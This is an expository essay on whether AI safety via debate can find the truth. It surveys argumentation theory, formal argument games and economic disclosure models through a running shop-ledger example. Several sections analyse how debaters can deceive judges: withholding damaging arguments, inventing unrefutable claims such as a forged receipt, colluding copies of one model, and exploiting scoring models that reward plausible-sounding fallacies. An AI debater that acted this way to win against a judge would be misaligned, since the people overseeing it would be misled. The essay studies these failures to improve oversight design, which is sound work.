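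But line 512 records a loan of 700, which the owner wrote in the wrong book, so sales actually came to 50,000. Alice and Bob have agreed on a falsehood without breaking a rule. Her reasoning is valid, he questioned it properly, and both were sincere. Rule 6 forbids Alice to pretend that Bob has granted something, but it allows them both to grant something false. The ledger game would not have exposed the error either, because the sum is right and any line the judge reads will contain the number Alice gives for it.

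The false assumption might not even come up for discussion. Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, illustrate this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Someone who says that all Fred's children are asleep adds "Fred has children" to the shared assumptions, unless a listener objects. Alice can add an assumption in the same way by mentioning "the sales in this ledger". The parties can't solve this by making every assumption explicit because, as Lumer points out, they would have to agree on whole encyclopedias before they could begin.

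If Bob had refused the starting point, Alice could not have won. But he could also have refused a true one, because the rules do not oblige anyone to grant what is true. An antagonist who grants nothing cannot lose, whatever the standpoint, so van Eemeren considers a discussion without common ground futile.

An AI debate gives Bob a motive that he lacks here. If he is rewarded when Alice loses and he knows about the loan, he will bring it up. A zero-sum reward can therefore expose assumptions that at least one debater knows to be false, but not false assumptions that both believe.

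### The epistemic objection and the reply

John Biro and Harvey Siegel raised the problem in 1992, with an example that Garssen and van Laar discuss. Two voters believe that the most handsome candidate should win the election. They argue about who that is, follow the rules, and agree to vote for candidate C. Biro and Siegel call the outcome irrational because the belief it depends on is unjustified. They add that the parties might agree on a bad way of reasoning, such as the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of red in roulette makes black more likely on the next spin.

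Biro and Siegel pose a dilemma for the theory. If its standards depend on what the parties choose to accept, they only describe what a particular audience finds convincing. If the standards hold regardless of what the parties accept, they are standards of knowledge and justification, and the parties' agreement is irrelevant to whether an argument meets them. Biro and Siegel favour the second option and hold that the central purpose of an argument is to lead from known truths or justified beliefs to new ones.

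Lumer reaches a similar view by asking why anyone should want to resolve disagreements. He answers that when two opinions conflict, at least one must be false, and false opinions mislead people. Agreement alone doesn't solve that problem, and Galileo was right even though he was intellectually isolated. Lumer says that a bare consensus can be true only by chance. He proposes that discussions should aim at a *justified* consensus, in which the parties share good grounds as well as a conclusion.

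If the starting points are true and the protagonist reasons deductively, rule 7 ensures that a successful defence ends in a true conclusion, so "by chance" is too harsh for this important case. But the rules do not ensure that the starting points are true. Nor do they ensure that a true standpoint will survive, since its defender may lack the evidence for it.

Garssen and van Laar accept that parties can argue reasonably from absurd starting points. They say that people need argument most where they have no agreed way of telling what is true, and that an onlooker who finds a premise absurd may be mistaken. Handsomeness, for example, might turn out to be a sign of political strength. They leave it to the relevant disciplines to test premises and to the disputants to choose their common ground. In their view, this does not make the theory relativistic, because the rules are the same for everyone.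 The parties can also make any starting point the subject of another discussion.

The rules of a critical discussion are stricter about ways of reasoning than about premises. Ways of reasoning must help the parties test a standpoint, and if they don't, the parties reach only a "pseudo-resolution", even if they agree. This requirement is meant to exclude the gambler's fallacy, but it is easy to get around. Two gamblers can adopt "after five reds, black is more likely" as a starting point and reason validly from it. The rules allow this because the error is now in a premise, which they don't restrict.

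The reply draws on critical rationalism, the philosophy of Popper and his followers, who hold that people can be wrong about anything and should look for errors instead of foundations. Hans Albert, a German critical rationalist, argued that any attempt to justify a belief completely must fail, because either each reason needs a further reason without end, the reasons go round in a circle, or the justification stops at an arbitrary point that becomes a dogma. He named this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who boasted of pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

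Siegel and Biro think there is a fourth possibility, that a reason can stand without further support as long as nobody has challenged it. Garssen and van Laar answer that this is their own position, because whether the giving of reasons can stop then depends on whether an antagonist objects. If objective truth is what matters, they argue, the audience's silence proves nothing. That seems right, and it applies equally to Bob's silence about line 512.

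Lumer argues that the trilemma holds only if deduction from earlier premises is the sole way to justify a belief, and that observation is another way. Alice and Bob, for example, could look at the loan agreement. The 1984 rules let the parties test a premise by observing something together, and Lumer is surprised that the 2004 version dropped this. The judge's check in AI debate is similar.

The two camps agree that the rules secure a standpoint's defensibility relative to whatever the parties have granted. Garssen and van Laar state outright that a critical discussion does not aim at standpoints that are acceptable "as such". It tests whether a standpoint is defensible against one antagonist with one set of starting points. Siegel and Biro, in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma* (2010), took this as a concession of their main criticism. *Question of Truth*, another contribution to the dispute,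 adds that Garssen and van Laar spent much effort proving that their rules set a standard, which nobody had denied, since any rules can do that. Siegel renewed the criticism in 2023, Garssen (2023) replied, and Siegel (2024) answered him and other critics in *Arguing About Arguing With Arguments*. They still disagree about whether a theory of argument should aim at truth, but someone who wants to use debate to supervise AI has already decided that question.

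### Truth as the absence of any challenge

One way to remove the dependence on a particular antagonist is to consider every objection that anyone could make. Bricman and colleagues, who trained a language model to debate against itself, ask in their final chapter what a flawless version with unlimited time could find out. It would look for a coherent challenge to a position, meaning a reason to reject it, then for a challenge to the challenger, and continue until it reached a position that nothing could challenge. They propose that such a machine should work with the following equivalence:

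P is true if and only if there is no coherent challenge to P.

Bob's questions don't refute the claim that the shop sold goods worth 50,700, but the loan agreement does, whether or not anybody has found it.

Bricman and colleagues do not offer this as a definition of truth. A claim is true because of how it relates to the world, and lacking a challenger is not such a relation. For a search procedure, it is enough if being true and lacking a challenger always go together, as they sometimes plainly do. If someone says that their keys are on the ledge, looking there checks the facts and also searches for the only possible challenge, a ledge without keys.

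One half of the equivalence is that a true claim has no coherent challenge. Bricman and colleagues think this follows from what a challenge is, and they note that anyone who attacks it with a counterexample already assumes that a good challenge shows a claim to be false. But this half holds only if a coherent challenge is one that nothing can defeat. Suppose the ledger's total is correct, but a smudge makes one 40 look like a 90. The smudge is a reason to doubt the total until someone holds the page up to the light. If it counted as a coherent challenge, a true claim would have one. The stricter meaning avoids this problem but makes this half of the equivalence less useful, because a debater who finds an objection cannot tell from the objection alone whether it can be answered.

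The other half says that a claim with no coherent challenge is true. This is much stronger, and Bricman and colleagues show how much stronger by rewriting it:

1. If P is not true, there is a coherent challenge to P. (This is the same claim in reverse.)
2. If not-P is true, there is a reason to accept not-P. (This assumes that whenever P is not true, not-P is, and that a challenge to P is a reason to accept not-P.)
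3. If not-P is true, there is a *sufficient* reason to accept not-P. (The challenge has survived an exhaustive search for challenges to it.)
4. If Q is true, there is a sufficient reason to accept Q. (Q simply replaces not-P.)

They conclude that the last line is the Principle of Sufficient Reason, which Leibniz named in the seventeenth century. It holds that there is a reason for everything. On this principle, a balance with equal weights stays level because there is no reason for it to tip one way rather than the other.

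Bricman and colleagues find the principle hard to refute, because anyone who offers a truth as a counterexample has to show that it is true, and in doing so risks supplying a reason for it. They also use an argument by the philosopher Michael Della Rocca. If some facts have explanations and others don't, there must be a line between them. Either there is an explanation for where that line falls, which nobody has yet given, or the doubter is just assuming that the principle is false. The objection to the principle is that philosophers have drawn radical conclusions from it, including that God exists and that nothing could have happened differently. Bricman and colleagues reply that giving up the expectation that the world makes sense would be just as radical.

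An explanation of a fact differs from a reason to accept it, and Bricman and colleagues give this difference little attention. Imagine that a coin tossed in ancient Rome landed heads, and that no trace of the result survives. The way the coin was thrown may completely explain the result, but no debater can give any reason to reject the false claim that it landed tails. Conversely, a detector may give excellent reason to accept that an atom decayed at noon, even if nothing explains why it decayed then. Debaters need reasons of the kind the detector provides, but much of the support that Bricman and colleagues offer is for the claim that facts have explanations. For example, they cite five psychological studies by Scott Partington, Alejandro Vesga and Shaun Nichols, whose participants judged that facts must have explanations even where people cannot know those explanations. An explanation that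 nobody can know, like that of the Roman coin toss, does not help debaters challenge a false claim.

The first of Bricman and colleagues' own reservations is circularity. They say they have shown at most that nobody is in a position to challenge the Principle of Sufficient Reason. To conclude that the principle is true, they would have to assume that whatever has no coherent challenge is true, which is what they set out to support. If the principle is false, the machine might complete its search, find nothing against a false claim and report it as true.

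The search might also never end. A sufficient reason may exist among more possible arguments than the machine can search, and ordinary language may always leave some ambiguity for the debaters to argue over. If the machine stops early, it has shown only that it found no challenge in the time it had. This is a particular problem for true claims, because confirming one requires searching all the possible arguments, while a single objection may be enough to refute a false claim.

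Bricman and colleagues' last worry is that a debater with unlimited resources could make up an entire universe in which its false claim is true, and answer every question about that universe without contradicting itself. Any advantage that commitments give the accurate side depends on the liar having limits, and this debater has none. An invented ledger, for example, can be perfectly consistent, and showing that it is false requires looking at the real one. Bricman and colleagues conclude that debaters who argue about physical facts need access to the relevant parts of the world, and some way of sharing that access.

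## Argument games and players who hide or invent arguments

The machine that Bricman and colleagues imagine searches for a challenge to a position, then for a challenge to that challenge. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung had formalized this pattern in 1995, in a model that records which arguments attack which others and ignores their content. Researchers have since turned his model into games between two players and studied what happens when the players decide which arguments to include.

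### Who wins on a given graph

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments with a record of which attacks which. One can draw it as a graph, with an arrow for each attack. In a variant of the shop's ledger example, line 512 might be a real sale. Alice's argument *a* is that the shop sold goods worth 50,700, because the lines add up to that. Bob's argument *b* is that line 512 records a loan, so 700 must be subtracted. Alice's argument *c* is that a receipt shows line 512 was the sale of a wardrobe. So *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*.

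Dung proposed several standards for accepting arguments, and the most cautious one yields the grounded extension. A set of arguments defends an argument if, between them, its members attack every attacker of that argument. The procedure for finding the grounded extension starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks. Each later round adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, until no more qualify. Here the first round accepts *c* and the second accepts *a*, because *c* attacks *a*'s only attacker. The third round adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {*a*, *c*}. *Strong admissibility revisited* equivalently defines the grounded extension as the smallest set that has no attacks inside it and contains exactly the arguments it defends. A finite framework always has exactly one grounded extension, and a computer can find it in polynomial time.

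The same result comes out of a game with four rules.

1. The proponent opens with the argument in dispute.
2. The opponent answers with an argument that attacks the proponent's last one.
3. The proponent answers with an argument that attacks the opponent's last one, and may not repeat any argument of her own.
4. They go on in turn until one of them has no legal move, and that player loses.

An argument is in the grounded extension exactly when its proponent has a winning strategy. If Alice opens with *a*, Bob can only play *b*. She then plays *c*, and he has no answer.

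The ban on repetition means that the proponent loses a stand-off. Bricman and colleagues give the example of two arguments that attack each other: London will be dry because the BBC forecast sunshine, and London will be wet because CNN forecast rain. A proponent who opens with the BBC argument loses because her only reply to the CNN argument would be to repeat her own, and one who opens with CNN loses for the same reason. A claim may therefore lose only because the graph contains no reason to prefer it to its rival, which does not make it false.

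If Alice keeps quiet about the receipt, nothing attacks *b*, so Bob wins. If she produces it, Bob can invent an argument *d*, that the receipt is forged. Nothing attacks *d*, so it defeats *c*, which restores *b*, and Bob wins again.

| Arguments stated | Accepted | Alice's claim *a* |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *c* | accepted |
| *a*, *b* | *b* | rejected |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *b*, *d* | rejected |

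Each verdict is correct for its graph, although the shop sold the same goods in all three cases. The rules of the game determine who wins once the graph is fixed, but they don't ensure that the graph is complete or that its arguments are true.

### One debate that covers every objection

A single win proves little in the game above, as in the dialogues of Lorenzen and Lorenz. A winning strategy in this game is a tree with a branch for every attack the opponent might choose. *Strong admissibility revisited* describes a family of frameworks in which the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of arguments, passing a million by 80 arguments.

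In *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, Caminada removes this weakness by making the opponent concede or retract arguments one at a time. The proponent claims that an argument has to be accepted, and the opponent answers that some attacker of it cannot be ruled out. Once every attacker of an argument has been retracted, the opponent must concede that argument and then retract whatever it attacks. In the ledger example, Alice claims *a*, Bob raises *b*, and Alice claims *c*. Nothing attacks *c*, so Bob must concede it, then retract *b*, then concede *a*.

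If *a* had a second attacker, Bob would have to raise it after retracting *b*, before he could concede *a*. A finished game that the proponent has won therefore covers every attack on her claim, so one transcript is enough to show that the claim belongs to the grounded extension, even if the opponent played badly. If the proponent plays well, the number of moves is twice the number of arguments that the game accepts or rejects, so a framework of 80 arguments takes at most 160 moves.

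The guarantee holds in only one direction, because a proponent can lose a game she could have won. In one of Caminada's examples, she can answer an attack with either of two arguments. One is safe, and the other is in a stand-off like that of the two forecasts. If she picks the second, she has to repeat herself and loses. She can avoid this by numbering the arguments. Those without attackers get 1, and the others are numbered by how many steps it takes to accept or reject them, so *c* gets 1, *b* gets 2 and *a* gets 3. If she always answers with the lowest-numbered accepted argument available, she never has to repeat herself. But to number the arguments she must know the whole graph, including the attacks her opponent has yet to make.

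*Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, by Caminada and Podlaszewski, presented an earlier version of this game that had a different flaw. An argument was in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent could persuade a maximally sceptical opponent, but Caminada notes that in some cases the proponent could do so only with the opponent's cooperation. In a zero-sum debate, the proponent cannot count on that cooperation.

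### When the players supply the arguments

A real debate starts without a graph, and the players build one as they speak. *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (Bistarelli, Meo and Taticchi, 2023) lists six types of dialogue, distinguished by their aims, and two are relevant here. In a persuasion dialogue, one participant tries to get another to accept a statement. In an eristic dialogue, the participants try to win by countering each other, whether or not they reach the truth. AI debate looks like a persuasion dialogue, but its players have the incentives of an eristic one.

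Henry Prakken's persuasion dialogues, from the 2000s, are among the best-known formal systems of the first type. A player can claim something, ask why, give an argument, concede or retract. A public list records each player's commitments. Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's list, giving an argument adds its premises and conclusion, retracting a statement removes it, and asking why adds nothing. Each reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it, and the current winner depends on whether an attack on the opening claim remains unanswered. When Alice cites the receipt, she commits herself to its being genuine. If she later says that the shop never issued receipts, Bob can point out the contradiction.

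Fan and Toni (2014), in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, prove what such a dialogue does guarantee. Their players build arguments together out of small parts. A player can state a rule, make an assumption, name a contrary (something that would defeat an assumption) or pass. Suppose Alice states the rule that if the lines add up to 50,700 and every line records a sale, then sales came to 50,700. She marks "every line records a sale" as an assumption. Bob names "some line records a loan" as its contrary and tries to establish it. Everything they say goes into a joint framework. The dialogue succeeds if Alice's claim is acceptable in that framework, by the grounded standard or by one of two less cautious ones.

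Fan and Toni prove that their protocols are sound, meaning that if a dialogue follows the protocol and passes a test at the end, its claim is acceptable in the framework that the two players built. This is much weaker than soundness in complexity theory, where an opponent can always beat the defender of a false claim. If Alice claims something false and Bob doesn't object, the dialogue can still be sound in Fan and Toni's sense.

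The paper acknowledges that players may state made-up rules. These can be impossible to challenge, because players in this system can attack only assumptions. If Bob states "line 512 is a loan" as a rule with no conditions, his argument contains no assumption, so Alice cannot attack it. She could attack it if he had to present the same statement as an assumption. A designer who expects liars should therefore at least forbid players from stating facts about the world in a form that opponents cannot challenge.

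### A reason to hide an argument

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, asked when self-interested players would reveal all their arguments. In their model, each player holds a set of arguments and reveals some or all of them, at the same time as everyone else. The judge then computes the grounded extension of the revealed arguments. The procedure is *strategy-proof* if revealing everything is a dominant strategy for every player. Players cannot invent arguments, because an outside verifier can tell whether a player is in a position to make an argument and excludes anyone who is not. Rahwan and Larson compare this to a court that disregards all the evidence of a perjured witness.

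Their example of a player with a reason to hide an argument has a chain of attacks, which the ledger can illustrate. Alice has two arguments that depend on the ledger, one that sales came to 50,700 and the other that they averaged 4,225 a month. Carol attacks both by saying she watched the owner enter a loan on line 512. Bob attacks Carol's argument by saying she was away that day. But Alice saw Carol in the shop, which refutes Bob. If everyone reveals everything, the judge accepts Alice's sighting and therefore Carol's testimony, so Alice gets only one of her three arguments accepted. If Alice hides the sighting, the judge accepts Bob's argument, rejects Carol's, and accepts both of Alice's figures. If the loan was real, Alice has made a falsehood win by staying silent.

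The sighting hurts her figures at a distance. One argument indirectly defeats another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. Here the path has three attacks, from Alice's sighting to Bob's argument, from there to Carol's, and from there to the sales figure. For players who want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible, Rahwan and Larson state the following condition:

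The procedure is strategy-proof if and only if no player holds two arguments of which one directly or indirectly defeats the other.

The path may run through arguments that other players hold, so a player can fail the condition without ever having contradicted herself openly.

The condition is enough to make full disclosure the best policy, but it is not necessary on every graph, so the "only if" half is too strong. Rahwan and Larson prove that half by deriving a contradiction from the single graph in their example, but a small change to the graph makes the claim false. If Alice also has the wardrobe receipt, and nobody can answer its attack on Carol's argument, Carol's testimony fails whether or not she was in the shop. Alice then gets all four of her arguments accepted by revealing everything, so she has no reason to hide the sighting, even though it still indirectly defeats her figures.

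A debater usually cares about one conclusion, not how many of her arguments survive. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, therefore give each player a single *focal argument* that she wants accepted. Their exact condition for strategy-proofness is that, whatever the others reveal, if a player's focal argument fails when she reveals all her arguments, it would also fail if she withheld any of them. This nearly restates the definition of strategy-proofness, and they admit that it is difficult to apply. They also prove that a simpler condition is sufficient, namely that no player holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats her own focal argument. Alice fails this test as well, because of the sighting. The simpler condition is not necessary, which they show with a graph like the one with the receipt, where a player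 fails the test but still does best by revealing everything.

Even where these conditions hold, a strategy-proof procedure guarantees only that the judge bases the decision on everything the players know. If nobody saw the owner write down the loan, even full disclosure leads to 50,700. The model also lets players reveal any number of arguments, but even an honest debater with limited time has to leave some out.

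Alice's silence worked because Bob made a claim that helped her. He would have little reason to help her in a debate with only two sides. Alice would then have to say that Carol was away, knowing it was false, and only the verifier would prevent that.

### Why it is hard to know what to say

Hiding an argument takes some skill, since a player has to know which of her arguments will hurt her. This can be hard to foresee, as in an example that Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues take from earlier work. A suspect explains that his identity card was found near the crime scene because somebody had stolen it. When accused of having been there himself, he says he was at "facility A" at the time. But nobody can enter facility A without an identity card, so his alibi contradicts his claim that the card was stolen. The prosecutor could not have made this attack before the suspect mentioned the facility.

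*Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) models a debate in which both players know the same facts, but each has private rules for drawing conclusions from them. Once a player uses a rule, it becomes public and the other player can use it too. If the public rules support both a conclusion and its opposite, and nothing favours either, the judge draws neither conclusion.

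The ledger can illustrate one of their abstract examples. Everybody knows that there is a receipt, that the owner's diary has the entry "700, Hill", and that the shop paid Hill 700 in March. Alice wants to establish that line 512 was a sale. She can argue for this from the receipt. She can also argue that the diary entry means Hill paid the shop 700, and that a payment suggests a sale. Bob can argue that the money was a loan which the shop repaid in March, but only once it is established that Hill paid the 700, and he has no way to establish that from the diary himself. Alice wins if she argues from the receipt alone. If she also uses the diary, she establishes the payment that Bob's argument depends on. The judge then has a case for each conclusion and accepts neither.

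Saying as little as possible can lose the debate for the proponent. In the next example, the opponent can already build an objection that the proponent can block only with an additional argument, so she wins by presenting her fullest case.

Governatori and colleagues prove that choosing which private rules to play at a given turn is NP-complete. In the worst case, no known method does much better than searching through every possible selection, and a player with 40 private rules has about a trillion selections. The judge, however, can work out what follows from the public rules in time proportional to their length. If both players knew all the rules from the start, the game would end in one move.

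The result is relevant to the premise that the truthful side can compute its moves. Alice may lose by presenting all her evidence, even if her claim is true and the evidence is good. An honest debater therefore cannot rely on telling the judge everything she knows. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the best selection of evidence may be obvious in an ordinary debate.

The same kind of difficulty can also protect a debate. In *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, Maher considers players who collude or spy on each other's arguments. He shows that games under the grounded standard resist both, meaning that working out how to cheat takes too much computation, just as some elections are hard to manipulate because it is too hard to work out which false vote would help. Under Dung's stable standard, the games still resist espionage, but whether they resist collusion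 depends on what the players want. Collusion is a serious worry for AI debate, where the two debaters are often copies of one model. Worst-case hardness is weak protection, though, because cases in practice may be easy, and easier still for a very capable system.

### Players who invent arguments

AI debate has no verifier who knows which arguments a debater is entitled to make. In the last part of their analysis, Rahwan and colleagues also remove the verifier, so a player can state any argument, including ones she does not hold. They prove that honesty about one's arguments is still a dominant strategy if, as before, none of a player's own arguments directly or indirectly defeats her focal argument, and if no argument she lacks directly or indirectly defends it.

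Bob's invented *d* shows how demanding the second condition is. The receipt attacks his focal argument, that line 512 is a loan, and *d*, the claim that the receipt is forged, attacks the receipt. An argument that Bob does not hold would therefore defend his conclusion, so the condition fails, and he wins by making that argument up. In a debate in ordinary language, somebody can nearly always think of something to say against an objection. Almost no debater could satisfy the condition, so the theorem gives no assurance in the setting where a designer would most need it.

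Sakama's *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (2012) makes dishonesty its main subject. He models a debate in which either of two players may use false or inaccurate arguments to win, and considers how the other can detect them. As he explains in *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (2013), each player starts with a private argumentation framework and revises it when the opponent states something new. The model can therefore distinguish a lie, which the speaker's own framework contradicts, from a bluff, about which the speaker has no view.

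The revision step makes undetected lies especially damaging. When Bob says that the receipt is forged, Alice can expose him if he has already relied on the receipt himself, or if she watched the owner sign it. Otherwise, she adds his claim to her own beliefs about the dispute and may honestly repeat it to the judge. *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model*, a preliminary report on simulated debates, found that dishonest arguments changed a player's chances of persuading the opponent or winning. It found no pattern linking a dialogue's outcome to the players' starting position, so it is of little use to a designer trying to predict when lying will help a player.

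The structure of the grounded extension suggests what a judge should check. Rahwan and Larson prove that every accepted argument is ultimately defended by unattacked arguments. In the three-argument debate, the unattacked argument is the receipt, or the claim of forgery once Bob invents it. A judge who can examine only one thing should examine the receipt, because a forged receipt and a genuine one lead to opposite verdicts. But an argument graph may rest on hundreds of unattacked claims, and a liar can keep adding more, whereas the ledger game always narrows the dispute to one line.

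### Replacing the judge with a score

Somebody also has to decide whether one argument really attacks another. Bob could say that the receipt is printed on blue paper and insist that this refutes it. Dung's model takes the attacks as given, but much of a judge's work in a real debate is recognising them. In 2023, Bricman and colleagues tried to automate this with an algorithm called ArgRank.

In Dung's graphs, an argument either attacks another or does not, and it is either accepted or not. A system in training therefore gets no credit for arguing slightly better than before. To allow for degrees, ArgRank asks a small language model how strongly each statement in a debate supports each other statement, on a scale from 0 for a full attack to 1 for full support. It then applies PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A statement gets a high rating if highly rated statements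 support it, and the algorithm recalculates the ratings until they stop changing. A debater's score is the average rating of the debater's statements.

This design is meant to stop a debater from winning by simply contradicting everything, because a debater who attacks at random also needs a position whose parts support each other. But the parts of a well-made invention support each other too. If Bob adds that the wardrobe was never in stock and that the owner has forged receipts before, his statements support one another and jointly attack Alice's, which is what ArgRank rewards. Bricman and colleagues write that deceptive parties do not necessarily bother them, because they rely on some positions being easier to defend than others. It is still an open question whether the true positions are the easier ones to defend.

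The team tested ArgRank on 35 debates written by ChatGPT, each about five rounds long, on questions such as whether to legalise euthanasia. Three team members who had not helped produce the debates each picked a winner, and the majority decided. ArgRank agreed with the majority in 19 of the 35 debates (54%), while tossing a coin would match it in 17 or 18 on average.

Part of the trouble lay in the language models that rated support. Bricman and colleagues tested several of them on 100 valid inferences and 100 fallacies that look much the same. One valid inference was: if the dog detects an intruder, it barks; it does not bark; so it does not detect an intruder. The matching fallacy keeps the first premise but reasons that because the dog does not detect an intruder, it does not bark. Given one inference of each kind, the smallest model rated the valid one higher about 70% of the time and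 the largest only 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the team rearranged the same phrases into inferences that were valid but sounded odd, such as ones about dogs that bark only when there is no intruder, models of every size did little better than chance. They concluded that the models were responding to whether an inference sounded sensible rather than whether it was valid. The largest model had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. A debater could exploit this weakness by making false arguments that sound sensible.

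The team also analysed the same debates with ASPIC+, a system that extends Dung's by representing the premises and inferences inside each argument. They translated the transcripts into its formal language by hand and computed which side's main argument was acceptable under the grounded standard. The results matched the human verdicts in 28 debates, or 80% of cases. This is a large improvement even for such a small sample, but the method relied heavily on human input. Because opposing arguments often end in a stand-off, whoever encoded a debate also had to say which premises were more credible. With the two weather forecasts, the encoder might add that the BBC is more trustworthy than CNN, which leads to the conclusion that London is dry. These preferences reflected the encoder's own beliefs, so some of the matches may have occurred only because the encoder and the people who judged the debates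 had similar beliefs.

Both percentages measure how well the methods matched human opinion about who had argued better, not whether the answers were correct. If a false argument had persuaded the three judges, a method that rejected it would have lost a point. Many of the questions, like the one about euthanasia, have no answer that anyone could look up. Testing whether a graph score favours the truth would require debates about questions with known answers, between debaters who have a strong incentive to invent a *d*.

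## Debaters who choose which true facts to reveal

If the judge could catch every lie, Bob could no longer say that a genuine receipt was forged, but he could still choose which true facts to reveal. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), for example, two language models accuse different suspects from a detective story. Both must keep to the story's facts, so they stress different facts in their opening statements. Economists have studied this kind of persuasion since at least 1981, mostly with sellers, lobbyists and lawyers in mind.

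### What silence gives away

Economists call messages verifiable if the speaker can only send true ones. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) treats such a message as a set of possible states of the world. The set must include the real state, but the speaker can be as vague as she likes. If a shop's sales came to 30,000, the owner may say "between 10,000 and 50,000" or "at least 20,000", but not "at least 40,000".

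Alice may gain nothing by being vague. Suppose she is selling the shop and can prove its sales, which were 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 or 50,000. The buyer knows that she wants him to think they were high. If they were 50,000, she would prove it, so her silence means that they were 40,000 at most. An owner with sales of 40,000 would therefore also speak up, to avoid being taken for a worse one, and so would owners with sales of 30,000 and 20,000. Only the owner of the worst shop has no reason to speak, so the buyer learns the truth from a single self-interested speaker, without any debate. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, call this the unraveling principle and treat it as the benchmark result of the field.

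He learns it only because he draws the right conclusion from her silence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between speakers could help a decision-maker who doesn't draw such conclusions. In general competition is not enough, but if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove his need to know much beforehand and to think strategically. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that the truth is fully revealed if, whatever it is, some speaker wants it known. Suppose sales were 30,000, and Bob wants the buyer's estimate to be low. If the buyer naively guesses 20,000, Alice proves him wrong, and if he guesses 40,000, Bob does. Neither has a reason to correct him if he guesses 30,000, which is the true figure.

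The speakers don't have to be able to prove everything. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) looks for ways of drawing conclusions that lead a decision-maker to the full truth even if he knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. It finds that "surprisingly little provability is needed" if he knows that their preferences conflict, because someone will always want to correct a mistaken inference. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) describes one such equilibrium, in which the listener believes one party's claim unless the other party refutes it.

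These results are the best economic argument for debate, since a zero-sum reward makes the debaters' interests completely opposed. But they depend on lies being impossible or easy to refute. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two perfectly informed speakers with opposed interests who can lie, at a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In some equilibria the decision-maker still does as well as if she knew everything, but these are fragile. In the robust equilibria, she gets only part of the information.

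The buyer also had time to hear every correction that anyone wanted to make, whereas a judge who supervises AI systems will usually have time for only a small part of what the debaters could show.

### Two arguments about five facts

Glazer and Rubinstein model a debate before a listener with limited time. Five facts bear on a decision, and each favours one of two debaters, Alice or Bob. The listener wants to side with whoever has at least three facts in their favour. Both debaters know all five facts, but each can state only facts that favour their own side, and the listener will hear only two statements in total. Glazer and Rubinstein score a debate rule by how many of the 2⁵ = 32 possible cases the wrong debater wins, counting a coin toss as half a mistake.

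Suppose first that only Alice speaks. If any two facts are enough for her to win, the listener makes ten mistakes, one for each case in which she has exactly two. Under the best rule, she wins only with any two of facts 1, 2 and 3, or with both 4 and 5. Whenever she has three facts, she has such a pair, because if at most one of her facts is among the first three, the others must be 4 and 5. So she never loses when she should win. She wins wrongly only when she has exactly two facts and they form one of the four winning pairs, which makes four mistakes.

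If the debaters each state one fact at the same time, every rule leads to at least five mistakes. One rule with exactly five arranges the facts in a circle and lets Bob win if his fact is next to Alice's. When Alice has only facts 1 and 2, Bob can beat 1 with 5 and 2 with 3, but he has to choose before he knows which one she will state, so the result is a coin toss, although he should win. Ten of the 32 cases end in a coin toss.

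If Bob hears Alice before he replies, the minimum falls to three. This rule achieves it:

| Alice states | Bob wins if he replies with |
|---|---|
| fact 1 | fact 2 |
| fact 2 | fact 3 or 5 |
| fact 3 | fact 4 |
| fact 4 | fact 2 or 5 |
| fact 5 | fact 1 or 4 |

Under this rule, Alice's opening fact commits her to others as well. If she opens with fact 2, she in effect claims that facts 2, 3 and 5 all favour her, because Bob wins if 3 or 5 favours him. Alice wins when she should lose if only facts 1 and 2 favour her, or only 3 and 4. She loses when she should win if only 1, 3 and 5 favour her, because Bob can answer 1 with 2, and 3 or 5 with 4.

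In the table, Alice wins if she opens with 1 and Bob replies with 3, but she also wins if she opens with 3 and he replies with 1. This is odd because the same two facts are revealed both times, and all five facts carry equal weight. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has this feature, and they suspect that people reason in a similar way. They asked 38 students at Tel Aviv University which city they would cite in reply to evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok, given equally good evidence that it had improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels. Half chose Manila. Another 62 students were given Amsterdam as the opening example instead, and 78% of them chose Brussels. The samples are small, but these choices make sense if a listener takes a reply about a distant city as an admission that the nearby city supports the other side.

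People would struggle to use the optimal rule because it requires a list of special cases. An easily stated rule requires the second speaker to answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. This rule makes seven mistakes, and no two-sided rule phrased in those terms does better. Requiring a single speaker to present two cities from the same group leads to only four mistakes. Adding an opponent can therefore make verdicts worse if the rule for judging the exchange is crude.

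Glazer and Rubinstein also found a rule under which the listener makes no mistakes, by dropping the requirement that debaters state only true facts. Alice names three facts that she says favour her, and Bob wins only if he shows that one of them favours him, so the listener has to check only one fact. Alice may now say something false, but as with binding claims in the ledger game, she can claim more than she has time to prove, and Bob can refute her if she is wrong.

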